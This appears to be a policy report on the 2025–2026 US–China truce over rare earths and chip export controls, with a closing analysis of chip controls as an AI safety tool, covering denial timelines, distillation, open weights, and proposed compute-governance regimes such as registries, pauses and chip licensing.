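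The two governments extended the truce by only two months. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent announced the agreement when Xi visited Washington in September 2026. It deferred tariffs, rare earths and technology restrictions to the next round of talks, according to *Five key takeaways from Trump's summit with Xi Jinping in Washington* (2026). On 9 November China extended its suspension of the October 2025 package to 10 January 2027, according to AsiaOne's *China extends suspension of new rare earth controls until January* (2026). BIS extended its suspension of the Affiliates Rule to the same date in *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026).

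China also extended its suspension of export controls on 16 American organisations that it had barred from receiving dual-use goods in April 2025, as Xinhua's *China extends suspension of export controls on 16 U.S. entities* (2026) reports. It still required licences to export the seven rare earths, and its ban on dual-use exports to American military users remained in force, according to Global Times' *China extends suspension of dual-use item export control on strategic metals* (2026).

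| Measure | Introduced | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese ban on dual-use exports to US military users | December 2024 | In force |
| Chinese ban on gallium, germanium, antimony and superhard materials for the United States | December 2024 | Suspended to 27 January 2027 |
| Chinese licences for seven rare earths | April 2025 | In force |
| Chinese ban on dual-use exports to 16 US entities | April 2025 | Suspended for two months from 10 November |
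| US Affiliates Rule | 29 September 2025 | Suspended to 10 January 2027 |
| Chinese package of six notices | 9 October 2025 | Suspended to 10 January 2027 |
| US rule on rented computing power | 19 November 2026 | In force |

The last measure in the table took effect on the day Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen. Shortly beforehand, Stan (2026) warned in *China weighs response to US chip curbs before Trump summit* that the measure could strain an unwritten bargain under which Washington holds off on new technology restrictions while China keeps exporting critical minerals. *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (Global Times, 2026) reports that on 17 November China's commerce ministry promised countermeasures "should the US side insist on going its own way".

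Trump and Xi were friendly in Shenzhen, but an hour-long meeting left the disputes over AI chips and export controls open (Ng, *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*, 2026). *Trump-Xi-Putin Shenzhen Summit Leaves Tariffs And Chip Controls Unresolved* (EconoTimes, 2026) found no new agreement on tariffs, rare earths or technology. The next day, US Trade Representative Jamieson Greer said China would have to ship rare earths faster and in larger volumes before Washington considered another extension of the pact with China (EconoTimes, *Greer says rare-earth shipments must rise for China pact extension*, 2026).

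China could have carried out its threat by doing nothing, because its suspension of the gallium ban was due to end on 27 November. Instead, it extended the suspension on 24 November. A week later the commerce ministry was still protesting against American export controls but named no countermeasure, according to Xinhua's *Chinese commerce ministry firmly opposes U.S. business advisory on China* (2026).

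Beijing therefore appears not to have acted on its threat by early December, although it may still do so. It threatened to act if Washington persisted, and data centres with Chinese customers have until 17 February 2027 to obtain licences, so Chinese officials can wait to see how many licences BIS grants. They can also retaliate without announcing it, by processing rare-earth licences slowly. But American officials had been complaining about slow deliveries since at least September, so the delays can't simply be a response to the November rule.

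### Whether mutual vulnerability restrains both sides

Natalucci and Rebucci, writing three months before that rule, argue that each country can now do the other so much economic harm that neither dares to push for a complete break. They compare this to the Cold War doctrine of mutually assured destruction. The weaker side can deter the stronger without matching its power, as long as it can inflict harm that the stronger side finds unacceptable. They expect several years of "unstable stability", with occasional confrontations that end when both sides back down.

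They set this against the older view that the United States can use its control of chip technology without fearing a serious reply. The two views lead to different predictions:

| | If only the United States has real leverage | If both sides are vulnerable |
|---|---|---|
| Escalation | Washington escalates and China gives way or responds symbolically | Both escalate, and China's response does comparable damage |
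| Settlement | China makes one-sided concessions | Both stand down but keep their controls ready |
| What companies discuss | American restrictions only | Chinese restrictions as well, increasingly |

The events of 2025 support the first two predictions of mutual vulnerability. On the third, Natalucci and Rebucci measured how often companies around the world mentioned each country's restrictions in calls with investors. American restrictions dominated these mentions from 2019 to late 2024. Mentions of Chinese restrictions then rose quickly, and by the end of 2025 the gap between the two had shrunk to less than ten percentage points.

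This evidence makes it hard to argue that China has no serious leverage, but it is much weaker support for the claim that fear of that leverage restrains either government. Companies talk about whatever disrupts their business, so executives would have mentioned the Chinese controls on the calls whether or not the controls deterred Washington. Natalucci and Rebucci also published their first two predictions after the predicted events had happened.

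Ordinary bargaining would have produced much the same record. A government that expects to negotiate has reason to introduce a restriction, offer to suspend it and keep it available for the next round. The limits on chip design software, which Washington imposed in May 2025 and soon eased, fit this pattern. The Busan deal also covered soybeans and tariffs, which have little to do with either side's ability to cripple the other. If deterrence alone explained their restraint, each government would hold back even without concessions from the other.

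The November 2026 rule is a better test because it came after the theory, and the theory does not explain it very well. Washington tightened chip controls while China's hold on rare earths was intact, so fear of retaliation did not prevent the rule. China then threatened countermeasures but apparently took none, although it had retaliated earlier in the truce. China Daily's *China hits back at US with countermeasures* (2026) reports that in August, when the US telecommunications regulator restricted more Chinese companies, Beijing tightened export controls on drone parts and penalised six American entities. The ministry called those measures "overall restrained", and they did not cover rare earths.

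Both governments did hold back in November, as Natalucci and Rebucci could point out. The rule lets BIS approve rentals case by case and allows Chinese companies to keep renting chips inside the United States. Washington also left the Affiliates Rule suspended, and Beijing kept allowing gallium exports. But Natalucci and Rebucci's theory predicts both restraint and confrontations, so it rules out very little besides a complete break or surrender by one side.

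China also wanted a tariff deal, which gave it another reason to hold back. The two governments were discussing tariff cuts on about $30 billion of imports from each country, and a new minerals ban could have ended those talks. Deterrence probably explains why neither side has used its strongest measures, but bargaining better explains what each has suspended and for how long. If the truce lapsed and both sides still left their strongest measures unused, that would be clearer evidence of deterrence.

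### Which side escapes first

Unlike a nuclear weapon, a chokepoint becomes useless once the other side finds a new supplier. Natalucci and Rebucci cite estimates that China is 5 to 10 years from making its own chip design software or extreme ultraviolet lithography machines. They put meaningful independence from Chinese rare-earth processing at least five years away, even with optimistic investment. Because these ranges overlap, we can't tell from them which side will end its dependence first.

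Which country ends its dependence on the other first matters a great deal. In the earlier example, a new control was worth 3 to the United States, and retaliation, if certain, would do it 10 in harm. Suppose that this harm falls steadily to zero as the United States builds its own processing plants, and that the control's value falls steadily to zero as China replaces American technology. The table shows when the control's value first exceeds the harm from retaliation.

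| Years until the US can do without Chinese processing | Years until China can do without US chip technology | When the US gains from breaking the truce |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 10 | After 4.1 years |
| 7 | 10 | After 6.2 years |
| 7 | 7 | Never |
| 10 | 5 | Never |

The United States gains from breaking the truce only if it would stop depending on Chinese rare earths before China stops depending on American technology, and in that case it is tempted to break the truce even before it is independent. In the last row, Washington never has a reason to do so, because its chip control loses value sooner than China's rare-earth threat does. But China is then the more dangerous side, because once it no longer needs American technology, it can cut off rare earths without fearing a chip embargo in return.

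If Beijing believed that new processing plants would end US dependence on Chinese rare earths within five years, it would have a reason to demand concessions now, while its threat to cut off exports is still strong. But cutting off exports would make those plants more profitable, as the 2010 quotas did for new mines. China therefore does best by shipping enough to keep prices low and discourage investors, while keeping the power to stop. The slow deliveries since Busan put pressure on Washington but also give it a reason to subsidise alternatives.

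In 2025 the Pentagon took a stake in MP Materials, the current owner of the Mountain Pass mine, and guaranteed it a minimum price, which removed one of the risks that ruined Molycorp. The American military needs far fewer magnets than the car industry does, so a few plants could protect weapons production long before the whole economy became independent of China. If Washington cares mostly about weapons, its fear of retaliation could fade well before China's 90 percent share shrinks.

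### A stable truce and stable controls

A lasting truce is good for carmakers and soybean farmers, but it is little evidence that the chip controls are holding, since it may last because Washington keeps giving controls up. Since the spring of 2025, Washington has eased limits on design software, allowed the sale of increasingly powerful chips and suspended the Affiliates Rule. Natalucci and Rebucci add that it dropped planned sanctions on China's Ministry of State Security over the hacking of American telecom companies. Washington did not make all of these concessions in exchange for rare earths. Nvidia's lobbying probably mattered more for the chip sales, and Washington had other reasons to want calm with China.

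Despite its concessions, Washington kept the basic ban on selling China its best chips and did not repeal its lists of barred companies. Retaliation seems to work best against controls that are new or still in preparation, because a government can drop them without admitting that it has abandoned an established policy. For example, officials who feared a trade war held up the rule on rented computing power for six months. During that time, Chinese companies could keep renting restricted chips while the truce appeared to be holding.

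Suspending the Affiliates Rule has probably added little to China's compute directly, since any company headquartered in China already needs a licence for frontier chips. The suspension matters more for chipmaking machines and parts. An unlisted subsidiary of a listed chipmaker may still be able to buy equipment that its parent can't, and that equipment increases the domestic term of the compute ratio for years.

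The truce has held since November 2025, while the controls loosened for a year and then tightened from 19 November 2026. Washington wants the truce to hold under tighter controls, but that is the hardest combination to sustain. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in Miami on 14 and 15 December, when Congress may be close to passing new chip restrictions in the defence bill. Unless the two governments agree on another extension, the Affiliates Rule and China's October package will return when the suspensions end on 10 January.

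## Chip controls as a tool for AI safety

The truce over rare earths is about trade and military strength. Some supporters of chip controls worry more that very capable AI could cause a catastrophe whichever country builds it. They hope the controls can help in four ways, and each requires something different of the rules.

### Four aims

A lead in compute could give the leading country time to be careful. If American developers are a year ahead, they can spend several months testing a model without a Chinese rival overtaking them. This works only if China's compute stays low relative to America's and American developers use the time for caution rather than to build the next model sooner.

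Controls could also deny a dangerous capability, such as designing a pathogen, to people reckless enough to use it. This works only if their compute stays below the amount the capability requires, which a low ratio doesn't guarantee, and if nobody gives them a finished model.

A third use is to give governments a reason to join a safety agreement, by supplying chips only to members. For this to work, outsiders must have no good alternative, and governments must believe that the United States will deliver the chips if they accept the rules and withhold them if they don't.

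Finally, states may one day want to limit the size of training runs or pause them. Officials would have to know where nearly all the world's large collections of chips are, including the American ones, and what their owners are doing with them. Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, adds that rival states must be able to check this for themselves, because none will limit or pause training for long on trust alone. Barnett works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which favours halting frontier development.

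A policy can serve one of these aims and harm another. Selling chips to China through a registry, for example, would shrink the American lead but let officials know where the chips went.

### How long denial lasts

Denial weakens from two directions. The actor gets more compute, and better algorithms and data reduce the compute that the capability takes. Suppose that reaching the capability takes C units of compute today and the actor has A. If the actor's compute grows at rate g and the requirement falls at rate e, the gap between them, measured in logarithms, starts at ln(C/A) and closes by g + e each year. Denial therefore lasts

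T = ln(C/A) / (g + e)

years. Take an actor with about 760 H100s, the threshold in the November 2026 rental rule, which is enough for about 10^25 operations a year. If a dangerous capability takes 10^27, C is 100 times A. With the actor's compute doubling every year (g = ln 2) and the requirement falling threefold (e = ln 3), denial lasts about 2.6 years.

The table gives the result in years for other rates, with C still 100 times A.

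| Yearly fall in the compute required | Actor's compute doubles every year | Actor gets no more chips |
|---|---|---|
| 2-fold | 3.3 | 6.6 |
| 3-fold | 2.6 | 4.2 |
| 10-fold | 1.5 | 2.0 |
| 50-fold | 1.0 | 1.2 |

Chip controls can reduce A and g, but they have little direct effect on e. A perfect embargo extends denial by 1.6 years if the requirement falls threefold a year, but by less than six months if it falls tenfold.

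The actor's largest training run can also grow faster than its stock of chips, because it can devote a larger share of them to one model. According to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, training compute for frontier language models grows fivefold a year, while the total computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter grows 2.5-fold. With fivefold growth, the actor in the example would need only 1.7 years instead of 2.6. It could not sustain that rate for long, because it would soon be using all its chips.

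### How fast the requirement falls

The best recent estimate of e is very uncertain. In *The least understood driver of AI progress* (February 2026), Epoch AI guesses that the training compute needed for a given capability falls about tenfold a year, with an 80 percent chance that the figure is between twofold and 50-fold. This guess includes the training that developers do after a model has learned to predict text, which older estimates mostly leave out. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites a range of about twofold to sixfold from a 2024 study.

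The uncertainty is partly because companies often keep their training compute secret. Benchmarks also stop being useful once models score near the top, so few tests cover more than a couple of years. Some studies fit a line through a handful of models and get absurd results, such as a 30,000-fold improvement in a year. Others assume that every developer has equally good methods at any given time, which is clearly false.

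Researchers also disagree about what they are measuring. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) argues that most of the gains between 2017 and 2023 came from just two changes that save more compute the larger the model. One was the move to the transformer, the design behind today's language models. In small experiments that Epoch AI describes, a transformer needed 6.3 times less compute than an older design at 10^15 operations and 26 times less at 3 × 10^16. If this pattern holds, an actor with few chips benefits less from new methods, and denying it chips stays effective for longer than the table suggests. But the paper extrapolates from experiments of at most 10^18 operations to models trained with 10^23.

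A follower may also progress faster than the field. It knows that the capability is possible, can copy published methods and can learn from other companies' models. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* examines the models that reached each level of capability with the least training compute so far. It finds that the compute needed to reach a given level halves about every two months, which is roughly a 60-fold drop per year. This average depends on subjective weights, so 60-fold is best read as a high estimate. Still, the target of export controls is usually a follower, so its rate of catching up matters more for denying it a capability than the rate of progress at the frontier.

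Another Epoch AI figure, a 13-fold yearly fall, doesn't belong in the formula because it measures the cost of running a finished model. It comes from *The plunging price of thought* (Roodman, 2026), which tracks how much it costs to get a given score on five benchmarks. *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, 2026) gives the example of a 75 percent score on a test of PhD-level science, which cost 30 cents a question with an OpenAI model from January 2025 and four hundredths of a cent with another less than 18 months later.

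The price of running a model can fall without any change in the compute needed for training, as chips get cheaper, competition reduces profit margins, and engineers find ways to run the same model faster. A developer can even spend more on training to make a small model that is cheap to run. *The Price of Progress* (2025) finds that the price falls 5-fold to 10-fold a year. According to *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, the fall is about 3-fold after removing the effects of competition and cheaper hardware. Falling prices matter a great deal to an actor that can download or rent a finished model, but they give little help to one that must train its own.

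### Why a lead can last longer than denial

Better algorithms don't change the compute ratio, because both countries can use them. But even if China's compute stays at 0.14 times that of the United States, with both doubling every year, China will reach what the United States can do today after ln(1/0.14)/(g + e) years, where g is the continuous growth rate of compute and e is the continuous rate at which the compute needed for a given capability falls. That is about 8 months if the compute needed falls tenfold a year, and 13 months if it falls threefold.

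These figures are close to the gap between the two countries' models. Epoch AI finds that Chinese models have trailed the American frontier by an average of seven months since 2023, with a range of four to 14 months. The match may be partly coincidence, since the ratio is an estimate for the end of 2026 and covers all chips, not only those used for training.

A large lead in compute therefore gives a fairly short lead in time. Halving the ratio to 0.07 would add less than three months at the tenfold rate. Faster algorithmic progress would shorten the lead in time even if the ratio stayed the same. Controls can keep China behind for decades while delaying its access to any particular capability by less than a year.

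Even experts find it hard to judge the gap at a given moment. Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026) reports that in May 2026 Dario Amodei put China six to 12 months behind in the most dangerous cyber capabilities. Ten weeks later the Chinese developer Moonshot released a model that rivalled the leading American ones on key benchmarks. Amodei may still have been right, because a model can do well on benchmarks without being able to break into computer networks. But a government that planned to use a year's lead for safety work could find out late that it had only a few months.

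### Learning from a rival's model

A developer can reduce its training costs by training its model on large numbers of answers from a stronger model, a practice called distillation. Anthropic has accused the Chinese developers DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of distilling its Claude models.

Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) estimates that matching a model through distillation can take several times less compute, though probably not ten times less. Distillation doesn't require much data. Developers have distilled DeepSeek's R1 model with about 4 billion tokens, while MiniMax may have collected 100 billion from Claude. But models much smaller than the original lose a lot of ability. On a mathematics competition, the original R1 scored 79.8 percent, a distilled version with 32 billion parameters scored 72.6 percent, and one with 1.5 billion scored 28.9 percent.

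In the denial formula, distillation reduces C once. A fivefold reduction would end denial about six months sooner at the tenfold rate and 11 months sooner at the threefold rate. Developers can limit distillation by watching for suspicious customers or keeping their best models private. Chip controls can't prevent it, because the customer needs only an internet connection.

Distillation also can't put a follower ahead, because a developer in the lead has no stronger model to learn from. Epoch AI thinks that developers with ten times less compute probably can't compete at the frontier, even with good researchers and copied ideas. In 2025 Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on compute as the Chinese developers MiniMax and Zhipu combined. Zhipu's chief executive, Tang Jie, has said that the gap between American and Chinese AI may be widening.

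*AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026), from the British think tank Chatham House, is more sceptical. It argues that chips are no longer a lasting chokepoint, since DeepSeek built highly competitive models through better use of memory and synthetic data. Epoch AI estimates that DeepSeek's R1 took about 4 × 10^24 operations to train, roughly a tenth of its speculative figure for OpenAI's earlier o1. DeepSeek's success is good evidence that chip controls can't stop a follower from reaching a known capability, but weaker evidence that compute no longer matters at the frontier, because American developers can use the same techniques on far more chips.

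### When anyone can download the weights

Denial ends abruptly if a developer publishes a dangerous model's weights. A user then needs no training compute, only enough hardware to run the model. Epoch AI finds that the best downloadable models have trailed the best private ones by an average of four months since January 2026. If developers continued to publish at that pace, a capability could become available to everyone long before a small group could train it by the formula's estimate.

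Barnett notes that a frontier model may need 10,000 to 100,000 chips for training but only a few to run. The weights of the largest downloadable models take up about one terabyte and fit in the memory of a single server with eight H200s. A rich and determined group could afford a few of these servers even at the high prices on China's unofficial market, and no export control can reliably prevent it from getting them.

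The number of chips matters more for dangers that require scale. Someone who wants instructions for making a pathogen may need only one copy of a model, whereas a large cyberattack or an effort to automate AI research could require thousands. A group with 800 H200s could run about 100 copies of a one-terabyte model, though each copy can handle many tasks at once. China has enough chips to run hundreds of thousands of copies. Chip controls can therefore limit how much a state can use a published model, even if they can't stop the state from obtaining it.

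According to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, the world's capacity to run AI agents, which carry out long tasks by themselves, grew 4.6-fold in a year, while its capacity for 8-bit arithmetic grew 2.6-fold. Agents depend heavily on memory and on the links between chips, so a rule that measures only arithmetic capacity will miss much of this growth.

Automated research could also raise e. Barnett worries that a model able to do AI research could make rapid progress without another large training run. Epoch AI points out that many experiments need a lot of compute, which would favour whoever has the most chips. If so, automated research would help the United States keep its lead, but it would also make denial fail sooner against everyone else.

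### Four designs

Several researchers have proposed systems that would do more for safety than the present controls.

In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, Belfield (2024) suggests a Secure Chips Agreement modelled on the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. That treaty stops members from exporting nuclear material to states that don't follow the International Atomic Energy Agency's safeguards. Under Belfield's plan, a new International AI Agency would set safety and security standards for frontier AI, and only states that met them could import large quantities of the best chips. Their governments would have to assess risky training runs in advance, inspect data centres and test models before release.

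*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) proposes a system that would let governments stop large training runs everywhere. Chips would have built-in limits on how many operations they could perform or how many other chips they could connect to. A global registry would track them from factory to user, and governments would control exports and production. According to the proposal, the system would fail if any of these three parts were missing.

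In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) propose using chip controls mainly against terrorists and small pariah states. They expect the United States and China to cooperate on this out of self-interest, as Washington and Moscow did in securing nuclear material after the Cold War. The paper relies on deterrence to keep the great powers from racing for dominance. Each would know that its rivals might sabotage a project that threatened them, first by hacking it and in extreme cases by bombing its data centres.

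In a short article, Chatham House proposes three layers of control, all of which an adversary would have to get around. Governments would limit the compute available for training powerful models, control who may run them and for what, and check who rents computing power through the cloud. The article doesn't specify inspections or penalties, so some of its entries in the table are inferences.

| Design | Who gains most by cheating | How others would notice | What a member loses by leaving |
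|---|---|---|---|
| Belfield's chip agreement | A country that attracts developers with lax rules | Chip registry and random audits | New chips |
| Al Ramiah and colleagues' pause | A state that keeps training in secret | Registry, audits and monitored chips | New chips, and perhaps the use of its present ones |
| Hendrycks and colleagues' strategy | Smugglers, or a state with a hidden project | Licences, cameras, inspections and spies | Protection from sabotage |
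| Chatham House's layers | A cloud company or country with weak checks | Cloud companies' customer records | Rented compute and access to frontier models |

### Who would cheat

Governments have the least reason to cheat on a plan that keeps chips from terrorists. China and the United States would both be in danger if a terrorist group built a biological weapon, so neither gains much by supplying such a group with chips. In the supplier game, this is the case where selling harms the seller's own security. Smugglers would still profit from selling, and governments could disagree over which small states count as pariahs.

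A pause creates the greatest temptation to cheat, since a state that secretly kept training could overtake everyone who had stopped. Hendrycks and colleagues reject voluntary pauses for this reason. They argue that armed forces want the capabilities that would trigger a pause, and that a treaty without verification would be unenforceable. Barnett answers that leaders frightened enough to stop their own developers would probably be willing to enforce the rules on others. That is plausible at the start of a pause, but some of the fear might fade after a few years without incident.

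Belfield expects members of the chip agreement to police one another out of self-interest. A country that regulates its own developers doesn't want them to move to a "compute haven", Belfield's term for a place with many chips and few rules. This incentive depends on governments already having strict rules for their developers.

Chatham House's controls on running models would be least effective against developers who publish weights, because people could then run the models on their own machines and cloud companies couldn't stop them by refusing service.

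### How others would notice

Belfield would begin the registry with reports from just six companies: Nvidia, TSMC, Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta. Inspectors could check a random sample of chips instead of every one. If 5 percent of a country's registered chips had disappeared, a sample of 60 would include at least one missing chip 95 percent of the time. If only 1 percent had disappeared, inspectors would need to sample about 300 chips to have the same chance of finding one missing.

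Sampling works only for chips on the register. When Belfield wrote in 2024, most assessments found smuggling to be relatively small. He also expected production of the best chips to stay within a few allied countries. Since then, estimates of smuggling have risen into the hundreds of thousands of chips, and Huawei makes a growing number of chips that no American company would report. A registry started now would therefore miss many chips.

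Monitoring a pause would get harder over time because training an equally capable model would take fewer chips, and inspectors can find a hall with hundreds of chips but not one chip in an office. Suppose the limit was 10^25 operations, about what 800 H100s can perform in a year. If the computation needed to reach the same capability fell tenfold a year, after three years a single H100 could train such a model in about ten months. If it fell threefold a year, 30 H100s would need about a year.

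Al Ramiah and colleagues propose that an expert panel regularly lower the limit, using tests that show when developers can reach the same capability with less compute. But lower limits would require inspecting ever smaller clusters. Barnett therefore thinks that a pause of more than a few months would also require restrictions on research, which governments might enforce by tracking and interviewing leading researchers. This would be far more intrusive than counting chips. A pause might itself slow these efficiency gains if most past gains came from larger training runs.

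Developers could also get around a limit on clusters by splitting one training run among many small sites. Governments could respond by lowering the permitted size of a site, or by asking internet companies to look for unusual data traffic between sites. Barnett expects a competent adversary could hide some of that traffic.

Hendrycks and colleagues propose putting sealed cameras in data centres and sending more inspectors to confirm that declared chips are still there. They also rely on spying, which makes sense for rival states that would refuse inspections. But a government with weak evidence of a secret project may sabotage a harmless one, and the owner may retaliate. To avoid such conflict, the plan needs good intelligence and more openness than either the United States or China offers today.

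### What a member loses by leaving

A country that left Belfield's agreement could keep the chips it already had, but Belfield argues that they would not help for long because new generations soon make old chips uncompetitive. If the remaining members doubled their compute every year and the country got no new chips, its compute relative to theirs would fall to half its original level after one year and an eighth after three.

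This is a heavy loss for a country that wants a competitive AI industry, but it may not matter to one that wants a single dangerous capability. If the compute needed to reach that capability fell tenfold a year, then two years after leaving, the country could use its old chips to train a model that would have needed 100 times as many chips when it left.

Hendrycks and colleagues suggest chips that stop working unless their supplier periodically renews a digital licence, and Belfield includes a similar idea. This would discourage states from leaving the control regime, because they would lose the use of their existing chips as well as access to new ones. But it would also let the supplier turn off other countries' data centres. Allies would be right to ask who controlled the licences, given that a US order led Anthropic to shut off two of its models in June 2026.

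Belfield proposes that the parties share control of large training runs, which could start only if all of them approved. This is fairer, but it gives every party a veto. Chatham House instead advises allied governments to diversify, so that no single country controls every part of their AI systems. Diversifying would protect them from changes in US policy, but it would weaken the threat of losing access, and Belfield's agreement relies on that threat.

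Barnett prefers renting out compute from a few large data centres to selling chips to many small buyers. Rented hardware stays where inspectors can find it, and the owner can cut off a customer at once. For an agreement or a pause, renting is probably the better way to share computing power with countries that Washington doesn't fully trust. Licensed rentals to Chinese companies could therefore be safer than licensed sales of the same chips, if data centre owners check what those companies do.

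### Whether controls fuel a race

A country that thinks a rival wants to keep it permanently inferior has reason to hurry and to distrust that rival's safety proposals. Hendrycks and colleagues make this argument against an American project to monopolise advanced AI, which they think China would try to sabotage. They also fear that officials in a race would accept a 10 percent or greater risk of losing control of AI because they would consider falling behind even worse. By contrast, the physicist Arthur Compton set a limit of three in a million for the chance that the first atomic test would ignite the atmosphere.

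Hendrycks and colleagues nevertheless support export controls, so their argument applies to a bid for dominance, not to every restriction on chips. But Chinese officials may not see the difference, since American officials often defend the controls as a way to stay ahead.

In April, Epoch AI expected that the compute gap would not narrow much for two or three years, partly because of the controls. During that period, the shortage of chips probably slows Chinese developers more than the added motivation speeds them up. That motivation will remain after Chinese factories can supply enough chips to end the shortage.

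The objection about trust is harder to answer. A pause requires Chinese officials to let foreigners inspect data centres, some of them military, and to believe that the United States has stopped too. Barnett points to the START nuclear treaties, in which Washington and Moscow accepted intrusive inspections despite deep mistrust. They signed the first in 1991, when CoCom was still restricting technology sales to the Soviet Union, so an embargo doesn't rule out such a treaty.

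However, the two sides in 1991 had nuclear forces of roughly similar strength. A treaty that froze compute today would leave China with about a seventh of the American total, so China would have good reason to refuse unless it got something in return.

Supporters of controls reasonably reply that because the United States withholds chips, it can offer them in exchange for inspections and limits on training. Without controls, it would have much less to offer. Belfield notes that current controls simply refuse chips to China, while a Secure Chips Agreement would give China a way to earn access.

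So far Washington has used this bargaining power to get a share of the revenue from H20 and H200 sales and calmer trade relations, rather than safety commitments. The H200 rule doesn't require buyers to test their models for dangerous capabilities. Offering older chips would probably win few concessions, since Beijing has kept out most of the H200s. Newer chips, or reliable access to rented ones, would be a more attractive offer. BIS could make safety tests a condition of its licences for large rentals.

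Smuggling creates another conflict between the present controls and a future agreement. By the middle estimate, China's smuggled chips could perform about 150 training runs of 10^26 operations in a year. Their owners have good reason to hide them, and Barnett warns that inspectors may have no records with which to trace them. Legal sales would have given China more compute, but with a registry, inspectors would have had fewer hidden chips to find. An amnesty for owners who declared smuggled chips could help, though it would reward people for breaking the rules.

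### Whether anyone has spent the lead on caution

The United States as a whole shows little sign of having used its lead to slow down. Frontier training compute was still growing fivefold a year in November 2026, and the best models' scores on Epoch AI's combined index of benchmarks were rising by 14 points a year. These figures don't measure how much safety testing companies do, and individual developers may hold back a model for weeks. But if the country had been using months of its lead to proceed more cautiously, at least one of the two should have grown more slowly.

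Competition among American companies helps to explain this. In September 2026, OpenAI's best model scored 166 on the index and Anthropic's best scored 164, according to Epoch AI's *AI software progress*. At 14 points a year, that gap was about seven weeks of progress. If OpenAI had stopped for three months, Anthropic would probably have overtaken it long before any Chinese developer did.

Chip controls don't restrict American companies at home, so they can't solve this. The national lead would provide time for safety work only if the government made the leading American developers slow down together, or if the developers agreed to do so in a way they could all verify.
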